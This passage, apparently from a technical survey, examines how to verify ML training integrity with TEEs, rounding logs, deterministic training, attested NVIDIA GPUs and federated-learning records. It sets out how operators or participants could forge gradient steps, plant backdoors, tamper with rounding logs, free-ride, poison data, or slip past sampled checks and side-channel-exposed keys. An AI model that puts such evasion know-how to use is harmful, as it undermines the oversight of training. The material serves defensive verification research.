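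CIFAR-10 took longer to check, so the timing tests used lower verification rates. Overhead was 13.0% at a rate of 2% and 30.6% at a rate of 5%. At those rates, the TEE would have only a 64% and 92% chance, respectively, of catching at least one of 50 forged steps. Matching the detection on the language tasks would take a higher rate and more time.

### The worst case for privacy

Ge and colleagues also prove an approximate bound on the privacy that forged steps could destroy. If an attacker forges M of T steps, the true privacy parameter ε′ can exceed the promised ε by a factor of

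ε′/ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1))

Here N is the number of examples in the whole dataset, not in a batch.

The N² term is so large because a forged step can depend on one person far more than an honest step can. With batch size B, an honest step includes a given person's record with probability B/N, and the record changes the average gradient by at most C/B, so the expected change is at most C/N. In a forged step, the attacker can send a gradient of length C in one direction if the person is in the dataset and in the opposite direction if not. The difference is 2C, which is 2N times C/N, and the formula squares this ratio.

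The RoBERTa run on QQP had 363,846 examples and 14,210 steps. With 50 forged steps, the formula gives:

√(1 + (50/14,210) × (4 × 363,846² − 1)) ≈ 43,000

A promised ε of 2 would become about 86,000, which is no protection. According to the paper, the factor can reach hundreds, but its parameters for the language tasks give factors of about 3,400 to 45,000. Even one forged step on QQP gives a factor of about 6,100, and at a verification rate of 10% the TEE misses such a step nine times out of ten.

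Ge and colleagues argue that a rational trainer would have no reason to mount such an attack, because making the model depend heavily on one person wouldn't make it more accurate. A trainer who wants accuracy would use patterns that many people's records share. If each forged gradient averages the contributions of k people, and no one person can change it by more than 2C/k, the 4N² in the formula becomes 4N²/k². With k equal to N, 50 forged steps on QQP would raise ε by only 0.5%.

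The argument applies only to a trainer who wants accuracy. Someone with access to the GPU might instead want the published model to reveal whether a particular person was in the dataset. A dishonest trainer already has the data and probably has easier ways to leak them, but differential privacy is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even for a trainer who wants accuracy, the increase isn't guaranteed to be small. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient based on many people's records may still depend too much on one of them, and that their tests don't rule out attacks designed to expose data.

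The tests don't cover backdoors either. An attacker who wants a hidden trigger gains little from a more accurate model, so the small improvements in accuracy don't show how many forged steps a backdoor would take. The clipping and the noise probably make a backdoor harder to plant, but a customer worried about causative attacks can't assume that 50 is a safe number.

### Logging the rounding decisions

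A check would need no tolerance if both machines produced exactly the same numbers. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this between different GPUs by recording how the trainer rounds. In their scheme, an auditor repeats the training on another GPU and compares the weights with the trainer's. Both train in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most differences because they start in the last digits.

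Rounding does not remove a difference when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer computes 2.4999 where the auditor computes 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the trainer records "down" in a log, and the auditor follows the log and also rounds to 2.

The log gives the trainer's rounding direction only for results close to a boundary and marks all others "ignore", because an auditor who followed the direction every time would sometimes round to the wrong value. For example, if the trainer has 3.0001 and the auditor has 2.9999, both should round to 3. The trainer rounds down to get there, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 2.

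With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as without rounding and logging, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For ResNet-50, each step produced 96 MB of logs after compression, so the full run of about 78,000 steps would need about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

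The two sides also store hashes of their weights in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare hashes down the tree until they find the point where the runs diverged. A judge then has to repeat only that part of the training.

A dishonest trainer could manipulate the log. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor uses, it can identify the results that lie close to a rounding boundary on both machines and choose which way to round each one. With n such results, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. However, all of them come from the agreed data and settings, so this gives the trainer much less control than forging gradients.

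Srivastava and colleagues argue that the effect is small because changing the GPU moved the trained weights by a distance of only 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. But the 1.1 comes from accidental rounding, and they leave the effect of directions an attacker chose as an open question.

A TEE could in principle follow the same log when it recomputes a step, then require an exact match. But Srivastava and colleagues tested only pairs of GPUs, and results may differ more between a CPU and a GPU than between two GPUs.

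### Making every machine round the same way

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn made all the hardware round identically, so they needed no log. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and never combines a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs already do so. It also computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides the work.

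They used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 GPUs for about four weeks. They published the data, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single consumer GPU or an ordinary processor and compare the hashes. Correct results match exactly, so any difference is evidence of a fault or tampering. But a forged step is detected only if someone repeats it, so Donaghy and colleagues rely on many volunteers to check the whole run.

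Exact reproducibility makes training much slower. In Gensyn's tests, ordinary training software ran 6.8 times as fast as the reproducible version on one eight-GPU machine and 5.2 times as fast on six such machines, not counting the time for hashing. The slowdown is close to that of training a language model inside a TEE, although the models and hardware differ. For a customer who already has a TEE, tolerating small differences and limiting their total slows training much less than exact reproducibility does.

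Some developers make training exactly repeatable without trying to match results across different hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, as an example. With such software, a developer can repeat a step on the same type of GPU and get the same result, but a CPU-based TEE that repeats the step may get a different one.

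The TEE could instead imitate the GPU's rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a method for testing how a GPU's matrix circuits round and reproducing their results bit for bit on a processor. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a similar emulator predicts every bit of a forward pass through a language model with 4 billion weights. The GPU can then use its normal, fast software, and only the verifier does extra work. This would suit a TEE that recomputes a small sample of steps, but an emulator would also have to reproduce the backward pass to check training.

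## Training inside GPUs that are themselves attested

The methods described so far treat the GPU as untrusted and check its results. NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that makes the GPU part of the TEE. The hardware then prevents the operator from interfering with the GPU's arithmetic, so nobody has to repeat training steps or allow for rounding differences. But the verifier has to trust the GPU's hardware and firmware as well as the CPU's.

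NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. The protection also requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, under AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, to run the training program and the GPU's driver, the software that sends the GPU its commands.

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100 and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. The start-up steps below follow their account.

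### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU, which then goes through a secure boot. Each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier, trusted piece has checked NVIDIA's signature on it. First, code built permanently into the chip checks the firmware of a small security processor, which then checks the firmware of the GPU's control processor. The driver supplies the control processor's firmware, but a malicious driver can't substitute its own version without NVIDIA's signing key.

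In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the host machine from most of its control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of its memory. Normally, the host's software can read and change the GPU's registers and memory over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. When Gu, Valdez and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do.

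Next, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of these keys, 32 of them for bulk data transfers. Each side also counts the messages it encrypts, so a message that an operator records and resends fails the authentication check.

The GPU must now prove its identity. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and certifies this key with the device identity key. A verification program inside the confidential virtual machine then takes these steps:

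1. It fetches the GPU's certificates and checks them against its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
3. It requests the GPU's attestation report and checks the signature.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and compares them with the GPU's measurements.

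If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and release the training job to it.

### What the GPU's report leaves out

The GPU's report has room for 64 measurements, which are hashes of firmware and configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. It doesn't cover the training program or the data, because the virtual machine sends these to the GPU only after the check. The report is therefore the same whether the GPU is about to run the intended program or a sabotaged one.

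| What the verifier wants to know | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Which operating system, GPU driver and training program the run used | The processor's report |
| Whether the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware | The GPU's report |
| Whether the program checked the GPU before using it | The program's code, which the processor's report identifies |
| Which data went in and which weights came out | The training certificate |

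The two reports also differ in where a verifier gets the expected values to check them against. The verifier can rebuild the virtual machine's image to compute its values, but most of the GPU's firmware is secret, so the verifier has to use NVIDIA's list of values. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released, but outsiders can't inspect what that firmware does.

### Binding the two reports together

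Valid reports from a processor and a GPU don't prove that the two chips worked together. An operator could train on an unprotected GPU and show the verifier a report from a protected one in another building.

Having the virtual machine check the GPU closes this gap. The processor's report identifies the code in the virtual machine, including the verification program. If that code starts training only after the GPU passes, any training certificate it issues implies that the GPU passed. The code must also check that the GPU's report comes from the GPU that holds the session keys. Otherwise, the operator could pass on a report from a genuine GPU while connecting the virtual machine to another device.

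Swapping the GPU later doesn't help the operator, because the new one lacks the session keys. When the GPU resets, it deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can read it.

A regulator who examines the run later would want a record of which GPU the program accepted. The program can provide one by including a hash of the GPU's report in the 64 bytes it may add to the processor's report, so that the processor's signature covers both. But the GPU evidence then depends on the processor's attestation key. An attacker who extracts that key, as the physical attack TEE.fail did in 2025, can claim GPU protection that doesn't exist.

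The connection between the two chips also has weaknesses. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves the queue pointers readable and changeable. The operator could use these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which the researchers consider a possible partial loss of integrity. They couldn't fully examine how training work reaches the GPU, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

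### Bounce buffers

A confidential virtual machine doesn't let devices read its private memory, and on current systems even an attested GPU can't read it. To send a batch of training data, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a shared, unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the batch, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The GPU returns results the same way.

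The encryption makes transfers much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this on a machine with B200 GPUs, which still use bounce buffers. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. Another test reached about 10 gigabytes per second with protection. More processor threads didn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single processor core.

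Slow transfers need not slow training much on a single GPU, because the weights stay in its memory and mainly the batches cross the connection. A batch of a million word fragments, at four bytes each, is 4 megabytes and would cross in less than a millisecond at 10 gigabytes per second. Images take up more space. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests of image classifiers on two GPUs, encrypting batches of 1,024 images on the processor took 6 to 9% of the running time.

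Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which matters for programs that send many short commands. In a test that imitated a language model producing text, Asad and Grunseid sent about 181 commands per step, and confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the commands once and had the GPU replay them as a single unit, the increase was only 4%.

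### Why several Hopper GPUs are harder to protect

Training a large model takes many GPUs, which must exchange data at every step. In data-parallel training, the simplest arrangement, each GPU has a full copy of the weights and computes gradients on its own share of the batch. The GPUs then combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, so every copy of the model receives the same update. Within one machine, this traffic normally travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

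Hopper GPUs don't encrypt NVLink traffic. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), H100s have to send data through the host to communicate securely with one another, which is much slower. NVIDIA later added a Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA leaves NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, but attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches.

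A customer who uses Protected PCIe has to assume that nobody taps or alters the signals on NVLink, but a regulator who suspects the machine's owner can't easily assume that.

Lee and colleagues estimated how much encrypting all the traffic between GPUs would slow training. NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that supported this, so they emulated it by running their own encryption code on the GPUs during training. They first compared the emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode. On a single GPU, the emulation's running times were within 16% of the real ones for image classifiers and differed by an average of 1.3% for language models.

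The cost depends on how the GPUs combine their gradients. In the usual method, ring all-reduce, they pass pieces of the gradient around a circle. With n GPUs, the pieces take n − 1 rounds to add up and another n − 1 to distribute. In every round, each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If a training step contains k all-reduce operations, the number of encryptions and decryptions per GPU is:

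4k(n − 1)

A training step has more than one all-reduce because the software starts exchanging gradients before the backward pass has finished. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 language model, needed 142 all-reduces per step. On four GPUs, that makes 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions. ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed only 5 all-reduces per step, which makes 60 encryptions and decryptions.

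On four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average across the models tested, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Lee and colleagues then grouped the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges, which reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to a factor of 3.0.

These results probably overstate the overhead for a typical large run. Each GPU processed only one example per step when training GPT-2 XL, so there was little computation relative to the exchange of gradients. The emulation also encrypted the data in software, whereas Blackwell has built-in encryption for NVLink.

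### Training speed on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested this hardware encryption on one machine with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each job with protection on and off, using the same GPUs and disks. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption reduced NVLink transfer speed by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

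The table compares their training results with those from the emulation. The baseline in every row is the same model trained on the same number of GPUs without protection.

| Model | GPUs | Time per step, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, default exchange size | 4, emulated protection | 41.6 times |
| GPT-2 XL, larger exchanges | 4, emulated protection | 3.0 times |
| Language model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
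| Same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 1.24 times |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | 1.11 times |

(A mixture-of-experts model sends each word fragment through only some of its weights.)

For the 41-billion-weight model in 16-bit arithmetic, a step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole difference to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since the matrix multiplications ran at the same speed in both cases. If slower transfers alone explain it, the GPUs must have spent about 60% of each step waiting for data from one another, because an 18% drop in transfer speed makes a transfer take 22% longer, and the whole step took 13% longer. Their program split individual layers across all eight GPUs, which requires a lot of communication. A training program that exchanges less data should lose less time.

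The paper's summary gives a training overhead of 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 24% overhead for 8-bit training. The paper attributes this higher figure to 8-bit arithmetic shortening the step, so that communication takes up a larger share of it. But the unprotected 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 16-bit one, so the cause may be something else.

The slowdown from confidential mode is easy to mismeasure. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier jobs could leave a GPU in a faulty state that slowed it. One of their early tests showed a 16% slowdown for a workload that lost only 2% after a reboot. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's usual timing and profiling tools, because they could leak information about protected data. Engineers therefore have fewer ways to find out why a protected run is slow.

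The overhead is similar to that of Ge and colleagues' protocol with an untrusted GPU, although they measured theirs on lighter fine-tuning tasks. Their protocol recomputes only a sample of the steps, whereas an attested GPU protects every step. Guo and colleagues reported an overhead of less than 10% for joint training on H100s.

NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs run models at up to 98% of their normal speed in confidential mode, but its figures are for inference. Asad and Grunseid's tests support this for well-configured systems, where inference slowed by about 1 to 3%. A customer who used 2% as an estimate for training would have underestimated the slowdown in those tests by a factor of five or more.

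### Direct encrypted transfer and later platforms

A newer technology, Trusted I/O, is meant to replace bounce buffers. The virtual machine attests the GPU, then lets it read and write private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe connection. The main standard for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which the processor, the GPU and the operating system must all support.

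*Towards TEE-Certified DP* presents bounce buffers as a limitation of Hopper and describes the B200 as fully supporting confidential training. But the B200 had the same limitation when Asad and Grunseid tested it. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver list bounce buffers as the only option for both generations. The first part of the necessary support entered Linux in February 2026. In June, the company Tinfoil (2026) still described Trusted I/O as a future solution.

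Blackwell improves on Hopper by encrypting NVLink and, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the GPU's own memory. H100s leave this memory unencrypted and rely on the difficulty of reaching it inside the chip package.

Blackwell's successor extends the protection beyond one machine. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the rack runs nearly as fast with encryption as without it, but Asad and Grunseid didn't test this platform.

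### Runs on many machines

The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many machines, each with its own confidential virtual machine. Every machine has to pass attestation, because a single compromised one can corrupt the model. In the one-weight example from the first section, an attacker replaced the correct gradient of −16 with 32. Suppose four machines each compute a gradient of −16 and average the results. If one of them returns 176 instead, the average is (−16 − 16 − 16 + 176) / 4 = 32, and every copy of the model receives the attacker's update.

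An attested coordinator can verify every machine before the run. With 1,000 machines and eight GPUs in each, it would have to check 1,000 processor reports and 8,000 GPU reports. It also has to confirm that all the machines run the same approved program. Each machine includes a public key in its report, as in the single-machine protocol, and the machines use these keys to encrypt their connections to one another. The operator then can't alter the gradients on the network or add an unapproved machine.

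These connections are slower than the ones in an ordinary cluster. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU to its processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then to that machine's GPU. Both trips between processor and GPU go through the slow bounce buffers. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processors to become the main bottleneck once a run spreads over several machines.

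Neither team measured this cost, but it can be roughly estimated for the 41-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, its gradients total 82 gigabytes, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU on an eight-GPU machine. Suppose two such machines train copies of the model and combine their gradients after every step. With ring all-reduce, each GPU sends and receives about 10 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes per second, this takes about a second in each direction, compared with 15.8 seconds for the protected step. At the slower rate of 3.5 gigabytes per second, receiving alone would take about three seconds. The software could hide some of this time by exchanging gradients during the backward pass.

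Machines also fail during long runs. A replacement has to pass the same checks before it receives the weights and connection keys, and the other machines must stop accepting messages from the one it replaces. Otherwise, an operator could cause a failure after the initial checks and bring in an unprotected machine.

The coordinator should record each change of machines. An entry could contain the training step, the identities of the machines that left and joined, hashes of the new machine's reports, and the hash of the checkpoint it loaded. The program can combine all the entries in a Merkle tree and put the root in the training certificate. A verifier could later check which machines took part at any step without the certificate having to contain thousands of reports.

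Even with a complete record, an operator can still choose when machines fail. If the run continues without a failed machine's share of the data, the operator can influence which examples the model learns from by switching off particular machines. To prevent this, a replacement machine should take over the failed machine's share of the data and its random state. The verifier also needs a limit on repeated restarts, for the same reason as in a run on one machine.

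### Attested runs so far

None of the papers described above reports a publicly attested pretraining run of a large language model. Chantasantitam and colleagues' attested training of GPT-2 was small and used a single machine. Asad and Grunseid trained far larger models on protected GPUs, but only to measure speed. They didn't audit the system's security or measure how long attestation takes.

Tools for ordinary developers were also at an early stage in 2025. RAND lists AICert, Mithril Security's tool for making training verifiable, but warns that it was still under development in August 2025 and unsuitable for production use. Outsiders can check the pretraining of Gensyn's Open-1B by repeating its steps, without relying on a TEE.

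## Joint training by parties who do not trust one another

In the runs described so far, one customer or developer supplied all the data. In federated learning, several participants train one model on data they keep to themselves. In each round, they train from the shared weights for a few epochs and send their changes to the model provider's server. The server averages the changes, usually in proportion to how many examples each participant has, and adds the result to the model:

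W(t+1) = W(t) + Σ (nᵢ/n) · Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change from participant i, nᵢ is that participant's number of examples, and n is the total for all participants. *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), dates the method to a 2016 proposal from Google.

The server can't see how a participant produced Δᵢ and nᵢ, which makes causative attacks easy. An attacker can enlarge its change to outweigh the others, as in the earlier four-machine example, or overstate nᵢ to increase its influence. The server can't reject a change just because it is unusual, since a children's hospital and a hospice will send very different changes even if both are honest.

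*A training-integrity privacy-preserving federated learning scheme with trusted execution environment* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2020) proposes a protocol in which a TEE helps detect participants who submit false training results. A TEE can do this by repeating part of a participant's work, as in other schemes.

### Repeating a sample of a participant's work

In TrustFL, also from 2020, each participant has a TEE that repeats some of the participant's training. Rizzini and colleagues describe a 2024 variant by Li and colleagues that moves the TEE to the server, so participants need no special hardware. The server picks some of a participant's epochs at random and repeats them, computing the matrix products on a GPU and the nonlinear functions in an SGX enclave. The enclave compares the result with the participant's update, and the server leaves the update out of the average if they don't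 match.

For VGG19, an image classifier, the check took 21.4 seconds per participant in each round. A server that checked 100 participants one after another would need about 36 minutes per round.

Suppose each participant trains for five epochs per round and the server repeats one of them. A participant who forges all five is always caught, but one who forges a single epoch passes four times out of five. If a participant forges one epoch in each of 30 rounds, the server has a 99.9% chance of catching them at least once. But by then, the forged updates from earlier rounds are already in the shared model.

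To repeat a participant's training, the enclave also needs that participant's data. Under the 2024 scheme, participants therefore have to trust hardware on someone else's premises with data that federated learning is meant to keep on their own machines. TrustFL avoids this by leaving the TEE with the participant.

### Exclaves and signed records

VerifiableFL also leaves the data with their owners and doesn't repeat any training. It runs each participant's training in an exclave, the integrity-only environment introduced earlier, which holds no secrets in software. Guo and colleagues are due to present the newest version, again called ExclaveFL, in November 2026.

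Secrets are a particular problem in joint training because a dishonest participant can attack its own TEE. In some earlier designs, the server attests a participant's TEE once and then trusts whatever arrives over an encrypted connection to it. The key for that connection is in the TEE's memory. A participant that extracts the key through a side channel can send invented updates that seem to come from the attested program. Keeping the attestation key in separate hardware doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the connection key.

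In VerifiableFL, the chip signs a runtime record after each task. The record is of the kind described earlier, and Guo and colleagues call it an exclave data record. The signature covers the update, so VerifiableFL doesn't rely on the connection, and even a participant who knows everything in the exclave's memory can't produce a valid record for an invented update.

A typical job has four kinds of task, each in its own exclave:

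- Training computes a participant's change from the current model and its data.
- The privacy step adds random noise to the change before it leaves the participant.
- Aggregation averages the noisy changes.
- The model update adds the average to the previous weights.

The software that schedules these tasks and moves data between them stays outside the exclaves, as does the service that stores the records, and nobody has to trust either. An operator cannot edit a record without invalidating its signature, or withhold one without leaving a gap.

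### A round with two participants

The one-weight model and toy hash from the four-block example can illustrate a complete round. The shared weight starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.05. Participant A has the example (2, 6) and participant B has (1, 3). One training step gives A a change of 0.8 and B a change of 0.2. The privacy step turns these into 0.7 and 0.5. Their average is 0.6, so the new shared weight is 1.6.

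Suppose the four approved programs have the measurements 37, 52, 18 and 73. The round then produces six records:

| Task | Code | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's training | 37 | 20 (weight), 11 (data) | 35 |
| A's privacy step | 52 | 35 | 06 |
| B's training | 37 | 20 (weight), 07 (data) | 61 |
| B's privacy step | 52 | 61 | 48 |
| Aggregation | 18 | 06, 48 | 77 |
| Model update | 73 | 77, 20 | 94 |

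The verifier checks the signatures and builds a graph with one point for each record. It links record y to an earlier record x if y used something that x produced:

in(y) ∩ out(x) ≠ ∅

In this round, the model update links to aggregation, aggregation links to the two privacy steps, and each privacy step links to a training record. In the next round, both training records should list 94 as the hash of their starting weight. The verifier can follow these links from the final model back to the first round without seeing anyone's data.

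### How tampering changes the graph

**Altered code.** Suppose B edits the training program to multiply its change by ten. The exclave runs the edited program and the chip signs a genuine record, but the code measurement is no longer 37, so the verifier rejects the record. B could instead run the edited program outside an exclave, but then there would be no signed training record, and the input to B's privacy step would have no source in the graph.

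If B replaces its example with (1, 4) in the second round, the data hash in its training record changes from 07 to 36, so the verifier sees that B's data have changed since the first round. If B changes the file while the exclave is reading it, the Merkle tree check fails.

B might skip the privacy step and send its change of 0.2 straight to the server to give its data more influence. Aggregation then lists the inputs 06 and 61. Both match the output of a genuine record, so a verifier who checked only for matching hashes would accept them. However, the graph links aggregation directly to B's training record, without the privacy step between them. To detect this, the verifier has to know which steps the participants agreed on.

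The model provider could leave out B's change and average only A's. The aggregation record would then have one input instead of two, and nothing would link to B's output of 48. A verifier who knows that two participants were supposed to contribute can detect the omission even if B's records are missing.

A model provider might also send different models to different participants to learn something about their data. The participants' training records would then show different starting weights. A participant can add a filtering task to show that it removed personal or harmful material. The data hash in its training record must match the filter's output. Guo and colleagues tested a filter for abusive language on Wikipedia text. It took 257 seconds per participant and added about 2% to GPT-2's training time.

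As with restarted runs, the graph alone doesn't rule out unreported attempts at the privacy step. If the program draws new noise every time, B can run the step 100 times and submit the output it likes best. Fixing the seed for the noise in advance could prevent this. Rizzini and colleagues mention two systems that use verifiable random functions, which let a verifier confirm that a participant drew its noise correctly.

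VerifiableFL detects deviations but can't stop them, so the timing of the audit matters. A verifier that waits until the end may find a forged update in round 3, after every later round has been built on it. Using artificial records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, Guo and colleagues verified all the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds, or about 20 milliseconds per round. A server could therefore check each round before starting the next.

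### The cost of the records and the emulated hardware

Guo and colleagues measured training speed with four participants over ten rounds. They compared VerifiableFL with unprotected training and with a simpler set-up that runs ordinary federated learning in confidential virtual machines:

| Model | Speed lost in confidential virtual machines | Speed lost with VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
| VGG9 (images) | 4% | 9% |
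| BERT (text) | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-2 (text) | about 4% | under 10% |
| LeNet (images) | 7% | 11% |

The GPT-2 participants each used an H100 GPU in confidential mode, while participants training the other models used CPUs. Ten rounds of GPT-2 training took 11,897 seconds with VerifiableFL and 10,721 seconds without protection. Almost 60% of the extra time went on scheduling and moving data between tasks, because each exclave is a separate virtual machine and the model has to be transferred from one to the next. Signing a record took only 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took about 0.7 seconds.

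Communication time grows with the size of the model, and the largest model tested, GPT-2, has only 124 million weights. The overhead for larger models would also depend on how much their computation time grows.

These tests didn't use real exclaves, which require a small change to AMD's firmware. Guo and colleagues couldn't make that change because the firmware is proprietary. On current AMD chips, a program protects its messages to the security processor with keys stored in the TEE's memory. A real exclave would instead exchange messages through a memory page that only the program and the security processor can access.

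They emulated the signing with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many PCs. It runs in the same virtual machine as the exclave, but at a higher privilege level, where the exclave's program can't interfere with it. However, the virtual TPM keeps its signing key in ordinary processor memory and shares caches with programs that an attacker may control, so the prototype still has a secret that a side channel might reveal.

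The timings should be similar on real exclaves, since AMD's security processor took less than 7 milliseconds to return a signed report. The stronger protection of the key exists only as a design. Rizzini and colleagues found VerifiableFL the most complete of the 13 systems they compared, but noted that no ordinary hardware yet provides the exclaves it needs.

### Sentinel and small devices

VerifiableFL was built for servers, but sensors, drones and other small devices can also train models together. Many have ARM TrustZone, a TEE that divides the processor into an ordinary side and a secure side. Sentinel, the system described in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, trains the model on the ordinary side and runs only a recorder on the secure side.

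Sentinel's designers add instructions to the training program that report its progress to the recorder. The recorder keeps one log of the order in which the program ran its steps, such as the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and another of important variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded data must not change during training. Gradients may come only from the backward pass, and weights may change only through the update step.

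At the start of each round, the server sends each device a fresh random number. When training ends, the device signs a hash of this number, the two logs and its update. The server checks the signature and the logs before averaging the updates, and drops any update that fails. This keeps a detected forgery out of the model, whereas a late audit of VerifiableFL's records would find the forgery only after it had entered the model.

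The tests simulated 100 participants over 30 rounds. In one kind of attack, an intruder diverted the program to a malicious update rule. In the other, the program followed its normal path but the intruder replaced its output. Sentinel blocked both, and the backdoors never worked. This was expected, because each attack broke a rule that the recorder checks. Loading poisoned data before training starts does not break any of the recorder's rules.

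On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the recorder increased training time by about 9 to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. The server took 2 to 6 milliseconds to check a report.

Sentinel also depends on more of the device's software than an exclave does. Its trusted computing base includes the added instructions and the privileged code that protects them. Its threat model covers a remote intruder who exploits a software flaw, but excludes physical attacks. Sentinel may suit an organization that owns all the devices and fears that someone will break into a few. It suits rival banks less well, because each bank controls its own machines and could change the privileged code.

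### Free-riders

Some dishonest participants are free-riders, who want to get the finished model without doing their share of the work rather than to sabotage it. A free-rider submits an invented update, most simply by returning the weights it received almost unchanged. If five out of ten equally weighted participants do this, the average change to the weights is about half of what it would be if everyone trained.

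Checking only the form of an update doesn't stop free-riders. Some systems make participants prove that their updates stay within a size limit, but as Rizzini and colleagues point out, anyone can pick numbers within the limit without training. Another system requires proof that a participant's model reaches a certain accuracy. Late in a run, the model the server sends out may already be accurate enough, so a free-rider could return it unchanged unless the required accuracy keeps rising.

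Repeating a sample of the work is more effective, especially if participants lose money when caught cheating. Suppose honest training costs a participant $1 per round, and the server keeps the $20 deposit of anyone it catches skipping the work. Skipping then loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 5%. The deposit would not deter a saboteur who values a working backdoor at far more than $20.

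A free-rider might also resend a genuine update from an earlier round, along with its valid report. Sentinel detects this because its random number changes every round, and VerifiableFL detects it from the starting weight. If B resends its first-round records in the second round, the training record lists a starting weight of 20, but the second round started from 94.

These checks show that a participant did some training, but not that the training was useful. A participant could run the approved program on a dataset made up of copies of a single record. Every signature would be valid, but the other participants would gain almost nothing.

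### Honest training on bad data

A saboteur can also run the approved program on false data, and every record will still be genuine and the graph will have the right shape. Suppose B commits to the example (1, −3) before the first round, although the true answer is 3. The gradient is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, so B's change is −0.4 instead of 0.2. Before noise, the average of the two participants' changes falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

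This is harder to prevent in joint training than in a rented cloud. A cloud customer computes the dataset's root from its own data, so the verifier has a trustworthy value to compare with the certificate. In federated learning, the data's owner may be the attacker, and the other participants aren't allowed to see the data. They can check that B used the same data throughout, but not that the data are true. Guo and colleagues exclude poisoning before training from VerifiableFL's goals, and Rizzini and colleagues warn of the same limitation in verifiable federated learning generally.

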